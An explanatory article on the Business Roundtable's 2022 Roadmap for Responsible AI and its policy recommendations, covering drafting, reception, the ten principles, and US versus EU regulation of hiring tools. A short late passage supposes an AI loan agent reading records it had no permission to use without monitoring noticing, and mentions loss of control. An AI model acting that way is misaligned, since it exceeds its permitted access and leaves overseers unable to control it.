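# The Business Roundtable's 2022 Roadmap for Responsible Artificial Intelligence

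## How the Roadmap was drafted and received

The Roadmap for Responsible Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten principles for companies that build or use AI. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies that lobbies the federal government, published it on 26 January 2022. The same day, it published the Policy Recommendations, a companion document with ten requests to the US government about how to regulate and support AI.

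The Business Roundtable has worked in Washington since 1972. Its members are chief executives, whereas the US Chamber of Commerce, the other business lobby relevant here, admits companies. The Roundtable says its members' companies account for one in four American jobs and almost a quarter of US economic output. Committees, each led by a chief executive, develop its positions on tax, trade, technology and other subjects. Chuck Robbins of the networking company Cisco chairs the association in 2026, and its aims for the year still include "responsible AI solutions".

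The Business Roundtable had over 230 chief executives as members when it announced the two documents (Business Roundtable, 2022). A member list from a year earlier (Business Roundtable, 2021) includes the heads of Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and IBM, but they are a small minority among the heads of banks, insurers, retailers, drug makers and energy companies, which are more likely to use AI than to sell it. The list omits Facebook and Google's parent, Alphabet, two of the largest AI developers of the time. Unless both companies joined during 2021, agreement among the Roundtable's members did not extend to the whole AI industry.

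The Business Roundtable uses the term Responsible AI for what it wanted from companies. Its AI web page bases the ten principles on three tenets: AI should be trusted and inclusive, it should be effective, safe and secure, and companies should govern it accountably. The Roundtable also sorts the parties involved with an AI system by role. A developer builds the system, a deployer puts it to use, and an end user interacts with it or its output. When a bank buys software that scores loan applications, the software firm is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the applicant is an end user. A bank that writes its own software is both developer and deployer.

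The Roundtable has used "end user" loosely. Its launch announcement listed end users among the companies whose experience had gone into the Roadmap, although the end user who most needs protection is usually an individual, such as a loan applicant. Business Roundtable's *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science & Transportation Leaders on Responsible AI* (2023) describes the contributors only as developers and deployers, which is probably more accurate.

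The Roundtable presented the ten principles as ones that businesses "should consider", and it announced them without a list of signatories.

### Earlier positions, 2018 to 2019

The Roundtable had already taken up much of this. In December 2018 it held a summit on innovation policy, with a session on the future of work under automation and AI. According to Business Roundtable's *Leadership in Innovation*, another session presented the association's plan for a national privacy law, and the speakers included Julie Sweet, then head of the North American business of the consulting firm Accenture. She later led the work on the Roadmap.

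"Innovation Nation", a policy agenda for 2020 and after, followed in January 2019. In it the Business Roundtable called for investment in workers and long-term research, fewer regulatory obstacles, a stronger position against foreign competitors, and a wider spread of the benefits. It wanted the United States to stay dominant in several technologies, including AI, quantum computing and advanced robotics. Among other things, it asked for a national privacy law and "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies try out new products with a regulator watching and some rules relaxed. The Roundtable referred back to this agenda when it launched the Roadmap. In May the Business Roundtable (2019) added six papers on particular technologies. Stephen Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone spoke for the AI paper and asked for more federal money and closer work with universities.

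The Business Roundtable (2019) set out the most detailed of these early positions on 10 June 2019, in a reply to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that had asked for views on its plan for AI standards. The Roundtable argued that government and business should develop standards together, that standards should vary by sector because the uses of AI do, and that the United States should be active in international standards bodies. It warned against "premature standards setting" for uses still at an early stage. It also asked NIST to bring companies and researchers together on explainability, the degree to which a company can tell people how a system's inputs led to its output.

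Business Roundtable's *The Promise and Potential of AI*, a short brief that accompanied the letter, is even closer to the later principles. One of its five requests concerns public trust. It calls for designers to build in safety and security "from the ground up", for algorithms and data to be tested for bias, and for government and industry to agree on standard forms of disclosure. The brief adds that many uses of AI, such as protecting computer networks, bring benefits without raising these concerns.

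By mid-2019, the Roundtable's list for policymakers already included bias, transparency and security. The Roadmap's novelty was to present these themes in 2022 as advice to companies about their own conduct.

The Roundtable justified giving such advice by citing its August 2019 Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation, whose principles, it wrote on its AI page, "can help set the standard" for responsible development and use of AI. The 181 chief executives who signed the Statement committed to lead their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders (Business Roundtable, 2019). The Statement replaced the association's position, held since 1997, that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders.

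The Statement does not mention AI. Its connection to the Roadmap is general, in that executives who acknowledge duties to customers and employees have a reason to care how their software affects those groups. The executives signed the Statement, while the Roundtable issued the Roadmap in its own name.

### Six months of drafting

Nearly everything publicly known about the drafting comes from Sweet, who led the work. She was by then chief executive of all of Accenture and had previously chaired the Roundtable's Technology Committee. Alfred Kelly, the head of the payments company Visa, chaired the committee by the time the Roadmap was published.

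Sweet gave the main figures to *Fortune*'s AI editor, and Kahn (2022) reported them on the day of the launch in *CEOs of America’s biggest companies detail how to achieve ‘responsible A.I.’* The chief executives began discussions only in July 2021. Sixty-one of them, from 18 industries, directly helped shape the text, and the Roundtable consulted the wider membership through surveys and workshops. Sweet called the result the consensus view. According to Meyer and Murray (2022), in *Why the Business Roundtable just released new guidelines for ‘responsible’ A.I*, she also told *Fortune*'s chief executive, Alan Murray, that the work took six months and that virtually all the member companies contributed. When Murray asked whether any company had objected, she replied, "Not to my knowledge."

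These figures are plausible, but they don't establish a "consensus". Sixty-one is a little over a quarter of the membership. In the remarks *Fortune* printed, Sweet did not say what direct involvement meant, and it could be anything from writing paragraphs to commenting on a draft. Members who answered a survey did not necessarily approve the text, and neither Sweet nor the Roundtable mentioned a vote. Members may well have had no objections, since a company need only consider the principles.

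The account also comes entirely from the people who did the drafting. Neither the Roundtable's announcement nor the two *Fortune* articles name a university, union, consumer group or other outside body that had a say in the text. Outsiders may still have been consulted, and the Roundtable did acknowledge that it was joining a discussion with "existing principles and frameworks". Yet its companion document, *Policy Recommendations for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), advised the government to draw on academia and community organisations, as well as industry, when it settles on best practices for AI. The Roundtable did not say at the launch whether it had followed that advice itself.

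Sweet explained the January 2022 timing by saying that companies had reached a "tipping point" and were starting to use AI across their whole business. She argued that principles had to come before that expansion because engineers cannot easily add them to a finished system. "You cannot reverse engineer responsible A.I.," she told both journalists. This engineering argument is reasonable, because a company that discovers after launch that its hiring software learned from skewed records may have to collect new data and rebuild the software, when the old version has already turned people away.

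Kahn also gave some political background. The European Union had proposed its AI Act, a single cross-industry law, the year before, and Congress was considering a broad crackdown on the technology industry. An earlier American proposal for a cross-industry AI law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, had died in committee. Sweet did not give this background as her reason for the timing, but an association that wanted to influence the American debate had good reason to publish before Congress acted. She argued to Kahn against a cross-industry law for the United States, saying it would add ambiguity and cost to the many rules companies already faced.

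### Were the documents a first?

Kahn described the two documents as the first of their kind to come from "an entirely CEO-led process", but did not give a source for the claim. The Chamber of Commerce, the obvious comparison, had issued ten AI principles more than two years earlier.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published AI principles, also written with its members, more than two years before the Roundtable did. Its technology centre set up an AI working group in July 2019, with members from a range of industries (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber’s C_TEC Announces AI Working Group*, 2019). On 23 September 2019 the Chamber released ten AI principles, which it had written with more than 50 member companies of all sizes (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2019).

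Kahn's wording can be defended on a narrow reading, since the Chamber credited companies rather than chief executives, and the only people quoted in its announcement are two of its own senior vice presidents. But this distinction means little, because all of the Roundtable's members are chief executives, so almost any project they direct will count as CEO-led. "Entirely" is harder to defend. The Roundtable has a policy staff, one of whom, Denise Zheng, signed the 2019 letter to NIST, and it would be surprising if 61 heads of large corporations had written the documents without such help. The Business Roundtable (2023) later described the process more loosely, writing that it had "worked with member companies" on the initiative.

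The two documents differ more clearly in their audience. Tim Day, who ran the Chamber's technology centre, called its principles a guide for federal, state and local policymakers. They ask for much of what the Roundtable would ask for in its Policy Recommendations, including reliance on existing law and rules that vary by sector. The Roadmap advises businesses, which the Chamber's list does not do.

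### Reactions

Murray wrote in his daily newsletter that the Roundtable had long advised government, but that advising companies on how to adopt AI for the good of society was new. He called it an example of "stakeholder capitalism at work", referring to the view of the firm that the 2019 Statement had endorsed. He doubted that the guidelines would make every company responsible, since the association cannot enforce them, but he thought it clearly good that chief executives were facing these questions before they used AI at scale. He added that it might have been useful for social media companies to do the same a decade earlier.

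Murray viewed the Roadmap sympathetically. In *The End of Shareholder Primacy*, Meyer and Murray (2019) had welcomed the Statement as a big and important change, and he now saw the Roadmap as extending that change to a new field.

Kahn was less enthusiastic, though he thought the documents could serve as "important guideposts" for companies of any size. He credited the Roadmap with offering practical guidance where many other statements of AI ethics stop at broad principles. He also saw an attempt to steer lawmakers towards rules that would not hinder companies hoping to cut costs and raise revenue with AI. He suggested that some advocates of AI ethics might have wanted something more prescriptive, but he quoted none.

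The two readings are compatible, and to some extent each fits a different document. Murray was mostly describing the Roadmap, while Kahn's suspicion applies most directly to the Policy Recommendations. But the Roundtable published the two together, which favours Kahn's reading, because companies that can point to their own principles are better placed to argue for light regulation. The executives may still have been sincere about the principles. Both articles appeared in the same magazine on the same morning and rely on interviews with Sweet, so they are limited evidence of how the documents were received more widely. A week later, the research firm Forrester gave a more independent assessment in *Navigating The Business Roundtable’s Roadmap For Responsible AI*, finding some of the principles refreshingly specific and others too vague to be useful.

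A House committee's files for a meeting on 23 June 2022 include the Policy Recommendations and the Roundtable's framework for a national privacy law, so the meeting may have been about privacy. The files do not show who submitted the papers or what the members thought of them. In July 2023 Kristen Silverberg, the Roundtable's president, sent the Roadmap and the Policy Recommendations to Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, the leaders of a subcommittee on consumer protection. The Roundtable had already briefed their staff on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST had issued that January, and Silverberg told the senators that the framework's core values were "closely aligned" with the Roadmap.

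## The ten principles for companies

The Roundtable wrote the ten principles for companies of every size and sector. It repeated much of the detail in July 2023, in its answers to questions from the White House science office about national priorities for AI (Business Roundtable, 2023). Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring AI models, paraphrases each principle in its article *Business Roundtable’s 10 Core Principles for Responsible AI*.

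In the White House letter the Roundtable also explained its three tenets. "Trusted and inclusive" stands for respect for the safety, dignity and autonomy of customers, end users and employees. "Effective, safe and secure" expresses the belief that effectiveness, fairness and security are inherent to Responsible AI, and "accountable governance" the understanding that people play a vital part throughout a system's life. The order of the principles, as Forrester lists them, suggests which tenet each belongs to:

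| Tenet | Principle | Who mainly has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and inclusive | 1. Innovate with and for diversity | Managers who staff AI teams and oversight boards |
| | 2. Mitigate the potential for unfair bias | Developers and deployers of high-consequence systems |
| | 3. Design for and implement transparency, explainability and interpretability | Developers, who inform deployers, and deployers, who inform end users |
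| | 4. Invest in a future-ready AI workforce | Employers whose staff build or work with AI |
| Effective, safe and secure | 5. Evaluate and monitor model fitness and impact | Developers before release, mostly deployers afterwards |
| | 6. Manage data collection and data use responsibly | Whoever gathers the data and trains the model |
| | 7. Design and deploy secure AI systems | Developers and deployers |
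| Accountable governance | 8. Encourage a companywide culture of Responsible AI | Senior executives first, then all staff |
| | 9. Adapt existing governance structures to account for AI | Risk, compliance and ethics teams |
| | 10. Operationalize AI governance throughout the whole organization | Executives who set budgets and assign duties |

The principles are only loosely grouped by the letter's tenets. The letter puts fairness in its second tenet, for example, but the principle on bias is near the top of the list, among those on trust and inclusion.

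A bank's loan-approval model is a good test of how much the principles require. It is a high-consequence system, meaning its output can significantly affect an individual, and the Roundtable asks the most of companies that build or use such systems. As in the earlier example, the bank buys the model from a software firm, but here it also adjusts the model using its own loan records.

### Trusted and inclusive

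In its principle on diversity, the Business Roundtable wrote that companies should strive to staff their AI teams with people of varied professional background, subject knowledge and "lived experience", and do the same for the committees and boards that oversee AI. Companies should also consider when to seek other perspectives, especially on high-consequence systems. A bank, for example, might put loan officers and people who have struggled to get credit alongside its data scientists.

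Forrester cited this principle as refreshingly specific, and argued that a team of similar people is bound to have blind spots. The praise seems a little generous, because the Roundtable sets no target and asks companies only to "strive". The bank could satisfy the principle with almost any team it had tried to make more varied.

Under the workforce principle, a company should identify which tasks AI will augment, change or eliminate, support the affected employees, and plan to retrain them or offer them new opportunities. At the bank, loan officers who used to decide applications might now review the model's decisions. *AI Innovation at Work*, Business Roundtable's January 2023 follow-up, says the best applications augment human abilities rather than replace them. But the principle itself allows for AI to eliminate tasks, and it leaves companies to decide how many jobs to cut as a result.

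The third principle groups together transparency, explainability and interpretability, terms that people in the field use inconsistently. In Forrester's usage, transparency comes from a "glass box" model whose workings people can inspect. The bank would have one if it used a scorecard that gave points for income and years in a job, and approved everyone above a certain total. Interpretability is for opaque models such as deep neural networks, whose calculations nobody can read as reasons. With an opaque model, the bank would need a separate technique, such as changing one input at a time and watching how the score changes.

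The bank wants explainability from either method so that it can tell an applicant that her short credit history, more than her income, led to the refusal. This explanation is exact for the scorecard, but for the neural network it is an estimate of what the model did and can be wrong.

The Roundtable's instructions about informing people vary a lot in firmness. Companies should tell end users when they are interacting directly with software that simulates a human, such as a chatbot. Kahn wrote that companies should "always" do this. Companies should also give deployers enough information and training to use a system responsibly. What counts as enough is a matter of judgement, but a supplier that gave a bank no documentation would clearly fall short.

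The Roadmap is much less strict about explaining decisions. It says companies should explain how a system's inputs relate to its outputs "where possible and appropriate", particularly for high-consequence systems, and say how much people oversee both. As Kahn noted, it does not specify a technique, and it accepts that different end users may need different explanations. An applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, while a bank employee may need enough detail to overrule the model.

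As a result, the firmest wording applies where less is at stake. A customer who asks the bank's chatbot about opening hours should learn that it is a chatbot. An applicant whose file a model scores in the background isn't talking to anything, so she has to rely on the softer instruction, which lets the company decide what is possible and appropriate. The Business Roundtable added that end users "should be able to know" when they are interacting with AI and to understand its output, which helps her a little. American law already gives her more, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to the specific reasons.

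### Which result is fair?

The Business Roundtable asks companies to safeguard against "unfair" bias wherever a system may produce significant, high-consequence outcomes for individuals, and to recognise the opportunities for AI to reduce human bias. Both points apply to the loan model, which could reproduce the prejudices of past loan officers or be less biased than they were. The word "unfair" makes the principle difficult to apply.

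In a hypothetical case, two groups of 100 people each apply to the bank for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. If the model predicts this perfectly, everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does. But the approval rates are then 60% and 40%, so anyone who thinks a fair lender approves both groups at the same rate will call the model biased.

The bank could approve 50 people in each group instead. Even with perfect predictions, it would then have to refuse 10 people in A who would repay and accept 10 in B who would not. It still makes 100 loans, but 10 of them are not repaid, which hurts those borrowers as well as the bank. A reliable applicant's chances also depend on her group. All 40 in B get a loan, but only 50 of the 60 in A do, or 83%. The bank has made approval rates equal but given up another plausible kind of fairness, equal chances for people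 who would repay.

A more accurate model can't remove this conflict, since the model in the example makes no mistakes. The conflict comes from the difference in repayment between the groups. If past discrimination in pay or lending caused that difference, some people will think the 10 bad loans are justified, and others will reply that lending to people who can't repay doesn't help them. A bank could choose either policy and claim to have mitigated unfair bias, because the principle doesn't specify which result is fair.

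Forrester counted over 20 mathematical representations of fairness and used this principle as its example of one too vague or incomplete to be useful. Forrester is right that the principle is vague, but a single definition for every company would not have been much better. Forrester thinks the choice depends on a company's strategy and values and on what the system is for. The Roundtable could have asked each company to choose a measure, write it down and defend it, but its 2023 summary of the principles doesn't include this request.

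The complaint was also familiar. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) reported that more than 20 firms had produced frameworks or principles for responsible AI by 2019, and warned that such principles can be vague, open to many interpretations and hard to turn into everyday practice. Rakova worked on responsible AI at Sweet's company, Accenture.

Sweet told Kahn that the group had wanted to give executives concrete recommendations but left methods open because AI was new and changing fast, and different industries and uses might need different methods. The Business Roundtable (2023) made a similar point to the Commerce Department in June 2023, arguing that some features of Responsible AI may not lend themselves to technical standards.

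This is a good reason not to prescribe a technique for explaining a neural network, since a better one may appear next year. It is a weaker reason for leaving fairness undefined, because the disagreement over fairness is mostly about values, and new techniques won't resolve it.

In its letter to the White House, the Business Roundtable conceded that best practice on proxy bias is unclear. A loan model with proxy bias isn't given an applicant's race, for instance, but uses her postcode, which can reveal it. The Roundtable asked for more government guidance on such questions before any requirements.

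### Effective, safe and secure

Under the principle on evaluation, as Fiddler AI paraphrases it, a company should set goals and metrics that capture a model's risk as well as its value, and check before release that the model suits its use. After release, the company should keep monitoring the model and adjust it when performance slips. The Business Roundtable lists fitness for purpose, accuracy and resilience as the things to watch.

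Monitoring matters because of drift, which occurs when the cases a model handles stop resembling the ones it was trained on. Forrester called the pandemic a real-world lesson in this danger. A bank's loan model trained on records from good years might have rated restaurant workers as safe borrowers just before the restaurants closed. The Roundtable lets the bank choose the metrics and decide how far the model's performance may fall before someone switches it off.

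Under the principle on data, companies should use training data that is varied, suited to the purpose and well labelled, and should correct human bias that the data reflects. Correcting bias is hard for a lender because its records show whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If loan officers used to turn down most applicants from one neighbourhood, the lender has little evidence to test whether those decisions were wrong.

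Under the security principle, companies should protect their models from malicious actors and protect any sensitive data used to build them. Meyer and Murray summarised this as a request for security safeguards "from the outset". The bank has to guard against thieves who want applicants' records and fraudsters who submit test applications to learn which answers raise a score.

### Accountable governance

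The last three principles overlap a good deal. All three deal with AI governance, meaning the roles, rules, budgets and reviews by which an organisation controls its use of AI.

The principle on culture calls for openness and critical thinking about AI risk at every level of a company. Fiddler AI divides this work between leaders, who set the values, and model developers, who build models that reflect them. Under the ninth principle, existing teams such as risk management, compliance and business ethics oversee AI, and the company adds AI-specific procedures only where appropriate. This suits a bank, which already employs people to check its credit models. The tenth calls for a dedicated budget, staff and clear responsibilities, and for enough training that everyone involved has a general understanding of the technology.

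The tenth is the easiest of the three to check, because a budget either exists or does not. But the Roundtable leaves the company to decide the most important question, which is who should be able to stop a profitable model. It does not say whether the bank's compliance team could overrule the head of lending. Forrester reported that some firms had begun to appoint chief trust officers or chief ethics officers, and it expected more to do so within the year.

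### What Forrester found missing

Besides criticizing the Roadmap's vagueness on bias, Forrester objected that it overlooks privacy and lacks two critical elements, testing and checks on suppliers. Forrester sells research on these subjects and referred readers to its own reports throughout the review, so it had an interest in finding gaps. Its objections still deserve an answer, though some are stronger than others.

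The one about testing is the weakest, since the fifth principle already covers evaluation before and after release, though Forrester meant more specifically extra tests of how several models interact with each other and with the ordinary software around them. Even if the bank conscientiously evaluated "model fitness" and its model passed every test on its own, the model could still fail in use because the website sends it monthly income instead of annual income.

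The Roundtable asks companies to equip deployers with information, which puts a duty on the software firm that sells the loan model. Its 2023 summary does not tell the bank to investigate what it buys, an omission that matters most when a supplier has something to hide. Forrester wanted buyers to do "rigorous due diligence" as well, because most companies buy AI or build it from other firms' components.

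Forrester's point about privacy was stronger. Privacy was one of five principles on which AI ethics guidelines around the world had converged, according to a 2019 survey cited in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022). None of the Roadmap's ten headings mentions it. The security principle covers the protection of sensitive data, but a bank can securely store data it should never have collected, such as a record of everything an applicant has bought.

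The Business Roundtable did take a position on privacy in its framework for a national privacy law. It wanted consumers to be able to see and correct the data that companies hold about them, and suggested that companies assess the effects on privacy before any high-risk use of data. In the 2023 letter, it called data privacy "critical for responsible, safe AI". But the framework is a proposal for legislation, and the Roadmap was the Roundtable's guidance for companies in the meantime.

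### Fit with the AI systems of 2026

The principles best fit a model that does one job, such as scoring loans. The Roundtable published them ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many companies now also use general-purpose models, which developers sell for many uses, and agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks.

The governance principles still apply with little change, because budgets and responsibilities do not depend on the type of software. The instruction to disclose chatbots also applies, and it matters more now that chatbots are harder to tell from people. Choosing a measure of fairness is the same problem whether a scorecard or an AI agent makes the decision.

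Monitoring needs more adjustment because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to be tested against. The bank would have to test its own use of the model, and test again whenever the developer changes the model. Decisions also become harder to explain. If an agent collects an applicant's documents, checks them and recommends a decision, the reason for a refusal may lie in any of those steps.

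The instruction to inform deployers has probably grown most in importance, and deployers still complain that information does not reach them. Mills (2026), in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*, reported in November that JPMorgan Chase, General Motors, Pfizer and four other large companies have formed a lobby called America's AI Deployer Council. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told her that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. He also worried that abruptly shutting down a model after a safety incident could create new risks for companies that have built it into critical systems. A bank that processed all its loans with one supplier's model would have this problem. The council is an interested party, but its complaint is some evidence that the Roundtable's advice has not been enough.

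The Roundtable addressed one newer problem, AI-generated "synthetic content", in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*, a later set of papers for policymakers. The ten principles and the 2023 summary of them omit catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon. They also omit loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop it from acting against their intentions.

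The security principle comes closest to addressing malicious use of AI, but it covers protecting AI systems from attackers, not attackers who use AI against others. The Business Roundtable mentioned AI-assisted cyber-attacks elsewhere in the White House letter, in reply to a question about national security. Monitoring accuracy offers only limited protection against loss of control. A bank could confirm that its AI agent's loan decisions were as accurate as before without noticing that the agent had used records it had no permission to read.

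Catastrophic risks from AI were already a concern in 2022, though it would be unfair to expect a guide for banks and retailers to have anticipated the agents of 2026. That year the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, told NIST that the first draft of its risk framework put too little emphasis on unlikely but catastrophic risks, and that an earlier NIST paper had included a passage on them. So the Roundtable was not alone in giving these risks little attention. It is also unclear whether it would have added them later, since it afterwards told the government that regulation should focus on "real-world threats rather than conjectural harm", though what this excludes depends on which harms it considers conjectural.

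The largest AI developers have since named some of these risks. *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House* (Nolan, 2026) describes a one-page voluntary accord that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in late September 2026, after dozens of AI security incidents in the preceding months. They promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, ensure their systems do not hack "in unintended ways", and bring in independent auditors. They also agreed to set up board-level oversight committees, which is close to what the Roundtable suggested to companies in 2022.

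## The ten recommendations to government

The Roundtable addressed the Policy Recommendations to the administration, Congress and regulators. It sorted them into four groups, shown here in condensed wording:

| Group | What government should do |
|---|---|
| Targeted and flexible governance | 1. Fit rules to particular uses of AI, in proportion to risk |
| | 2. Put AI rules into existing legal frameworks where appropriate |
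| | 3. Regulate in small steps and together with industry |
| Transparent and rational enforcement | 4. Encourage good-faith efforts to comply |
| | 5. Make clear who has to comply, and aim enforcement at "bad actors" |
| Global coordination | 6. Form a US strategy for international talks on AI |
| | 7. Help to write global standards |
| | 8. Align principles and definitions across countries |
| Education, training and awareness | 9. Invest in AI education at all levels |
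| | 10. Support training and retraining by industry |

To test these ideas, suppose an employer (the deployer) buys a CV-scoring tool from a software firm (the developer) and interviews only the top scorers.

### Flexible governance

The Business Roundtable wanted rules for specific uses in specific industries, "rather than broadly regulating any technology or application outright". For example, one language model can both score CVs and summarise meetings. A rule about hiring would cover the CV scoring without also burdening the meeting summaries, as a rule about the model would. The Roundtable also wanted regulators to compare AI with the alternatives. A human recruiter may be biased too, so showing that a CV-scoring tool makes mistakes would not be enough to justify restricting it.

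The Roadmap recommends that government look for gaps in existing rules before writing new ones. For an AI hiring tool, for example, an agency would list the laws that already cover hiring, identify a harm they miss, and try to clarify or extend one of those laws. If that failed, it would write a new rule that covered only the gap. This avoids duplicate laws, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the new rule. The Roundtable set no deadline for the search, so employers could be using the tool for years before the search ended.

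The Roundtable also suggested sandboxes and safe harbors, without describing either. In a sandbox, an employer might try an AI tool for six months under relaxed requirements. A safe harbor leaves the requirements in force but protects a company from penalties if it has taken certain steps, such as testing the tool every year. The Roundtable's framework for a national privacy law includes something close to a safe harbor. If a federal agency approves an industry's code of conduct, and an independent assessor confirms that a company follows it, the law should presume that the company complies.

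For AI, the Roundtable asked only for incentives for companies to assess themselves. It did not suggest that outsiders should check the results or even see them. An employer could therefore test its tool and find that women score lower than men without telling anyone.

### Enforcement

On enforcement, the Roundtable asked government to specify which companies in the AI supply chain are responsible for what, and to explain how existing rules apply to particular uses. This request is hard to fault, because an employer and its software supplier both need to know who is responsible for a biased score.

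The focus on "bad actors" is more doubtful, because the Roundtable did not define the term. The term fits a firm that knowingly sells a rigged tool. But most biased hiring tools were probably built by people who meant no harm but trained them on poor records. If regulators pursued only deliberate wrongdoers, the applicants rejected by those tools would get no help.

A milder reading is that regulators should go easier on companies that tried to comply. The privacy framework supports this reading because it lists intent as only one factor in setting fines, along with negligence, the harm done, efforts to reduce that harm, cooperation and past conduct. Including the same list would have made the AI recommendation much clearer.

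### Global coordination and education

The international recommendations are mostly about avoiding conflicting requirements. The Roundtable wanted countries to agree on what terms such as "AI" and "explainability" mean, and on how to classify risks. It also wanted the government to oppose data localization laws, which make companies keep data inside a country. Such laws can leave a developer with training data that represents only some of the people its system will affect.

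In May 2024 the Business Roundtable cited these recommendations in a letter to NIST, the federal standards agency. It asked for voluntary, industry-led global standards that would be stricter for the uses with the highest risk and impact.

The education recommendations cover school curricula, consumer literacy and apprenticeships. The Roundtable also asked for public support to supplement companies' own spending on training, which would directly benefit its members. Its request for more technical staff in federal agencies deserves more attention than it gets, because sector regulation depends on agencies that understand AI. For example, an employment regulator that can't examine a scoring model will struggle to apply existing law to it.

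### One law or many?

Kahn reported that Sweet objected to a cross-industry law because adding it to existing rules would create costs and ambiguity. A bank, for example, might have to document its loan model once for banking supervisors and again for an AI regulator that defines risk differently.

Existing rules can also cover more uses of AI than one might expect, even without a general AI law. Chief Executive's *As AI Risks Proliferate, CEOs Should Press The U.S. To Establish Guardrails*, an opinion article for business leaders, reports that the Federal Communications Commission confirmed its ban on robocalls without consent covers AI-generated voices. It also reports that the Food and Drug Administration explained how its approval process assesses medical devices that use AI.

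The case for a cross-sector law is that harms do not always fall within one agency's remit. A developer may sell similar scoring software to employers, landlords and lenders, and each regulator sees only its own part. A general law can also require testing before anyone gets hurt, whereas enforcement under many older laws starts with a complaint. And it gives people the same basic protection whether or not their sector has an active regulator.

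Some in business accept part of this. The *Chief Executive* article, despite its examples, calls for risk tiers with heavier duties for high-risk uses. The *Summary Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI* (2023) from SIIA, a software industry association, proposes a federal law that would set a baseline for high-risk systems and leave the details to existing agencies. This looks like a reasonable compromise because it keeps the specialist regulators the Roundtable wanted, but Congress would not have to wait for each of them to find its own regulatory gaps.

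Others in business worry about how a law would define "high risk". GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation* reports a speaker's warning against treating whole sectors as risky. He contrasted software that decides whom to hire with software that assigns drivers to rides. Both affect workers, but a wrong hiring decision usually harms a person far more than a badly matched ride does.

### The hiring tool in America and Europe

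Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool picks 100 of the men (50%) and 60 of the women (30%) for interview. The tool may have learned this pattern from past hiring. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), such tools base their predictions on historical data.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 already covers this case. It bans sex discrimination in hiring, whether a person or a program makes the selection, and a woman can win without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. She first has to show that the tool causes the disparity. Federal guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a problem, and here the ratio is 30 to 50, or three-fifths. The employer can then defend the tool by showing that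 it is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refused an equally useful but less discriminatory method.

The law is weaker in practice than this makes it sound. A rejected applicant doesn't see the selection rates and may not know that software scored her. In April 2025 President Trump also told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended disparities, although applicants can still sue. The law is also partly unsettled on who is liable. In 2024 a federal judge let an applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplies hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The Roundtable wanted government to clear up this kind of uncertainty.

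The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk in every industry. Before selling the software, the developer must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the software, monitor how it performs and tell applicants that it is in use. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of how the software was used in the decision.

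These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so employers may not yet have to meet them in late 2026.

The EU's and the Roundtable's approaches are closer than the debate suggests. The EU's high-risk list consists largely of specific uses, which is what the Roundtable asked for, and it covers hiring software but not everything else an employer does with AI. The EU also relies on self-assessment, so the developer of a hiring tool can normally certify it without an outside inspector. But the assessment is compulsory, and authorities can demand to see the paperwork.

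The Act also sets no limit on the gap between men and women. A split of 50% and 30% does not automatically breach it. The applicant would have to rely on separate European discrimination law, and the Act would mainly help her by giving her information.

A fair gap assessment in the United States would probably find this weakness, because federal law forbids discriminatory results but has no general requirement to tell applicants that software scored them. The Roundtable could support a narrow disclosure rule without abandoning any of its ten recommendations, and it has already told companies that end users should be able to know when they are interacting with AI.

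### What the Roundtable did not ask for

The Policy Recommendations propose no ban on any use of AI, no compulsory audits and no new regulator. They also do not mention preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

By contrast, in its privacy framework in the same House file, the Business Roundtable asked for a national law that would preempt state and local rules on personal data. It opposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies under the law, and proposed leaving enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general.

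The file belongs to a 23 June 2022 House subcommittee markup, a session where members amend and vote on bills. This was almost certainly the meeting at which the subcommittee on consumer protection approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act that day. The bill, which never became law, would have overridden most state privacy laws, as the Roundtable wanted, but it would also have let individuals sue after a delay.

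The Roundtable had no objection to preemption in principle. It may have left preemption out of the AI document because states had passed few AI laws by then. Preemption also usually comes with a federal law to replace the state ones, and the Roundtable was arguing against a broad AI law.

### The turn to preemption

Business Roundtable's position changed little over the next three years. In June 2023 comments on AI accountability, Business Roundtable (2023) advised the Commerce Department to conduct "a thorough gap assessment" before making new rules, and to regulate applications rather than the technology.

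The Business Roundtable repeated this advice in more detail in a later set of white papers. It opposed broad risk classes for whole sectors or categories of AI, and wanted policymakers to define "high-risk" together with industry and others. It also said that companies facing penalties for harmful AI-generated content should get a chance to fix the problem. The release is undated, but in it the Roundtable asks Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2023 and renamed in June 2025, so the papers probably fall between those dates.

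The Roundtable was also willing to support a new law if it was narrow enough. In the Roundtable's *Enhancing Trust in Digital Spaces*, the head of its technology committee urged Congress to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

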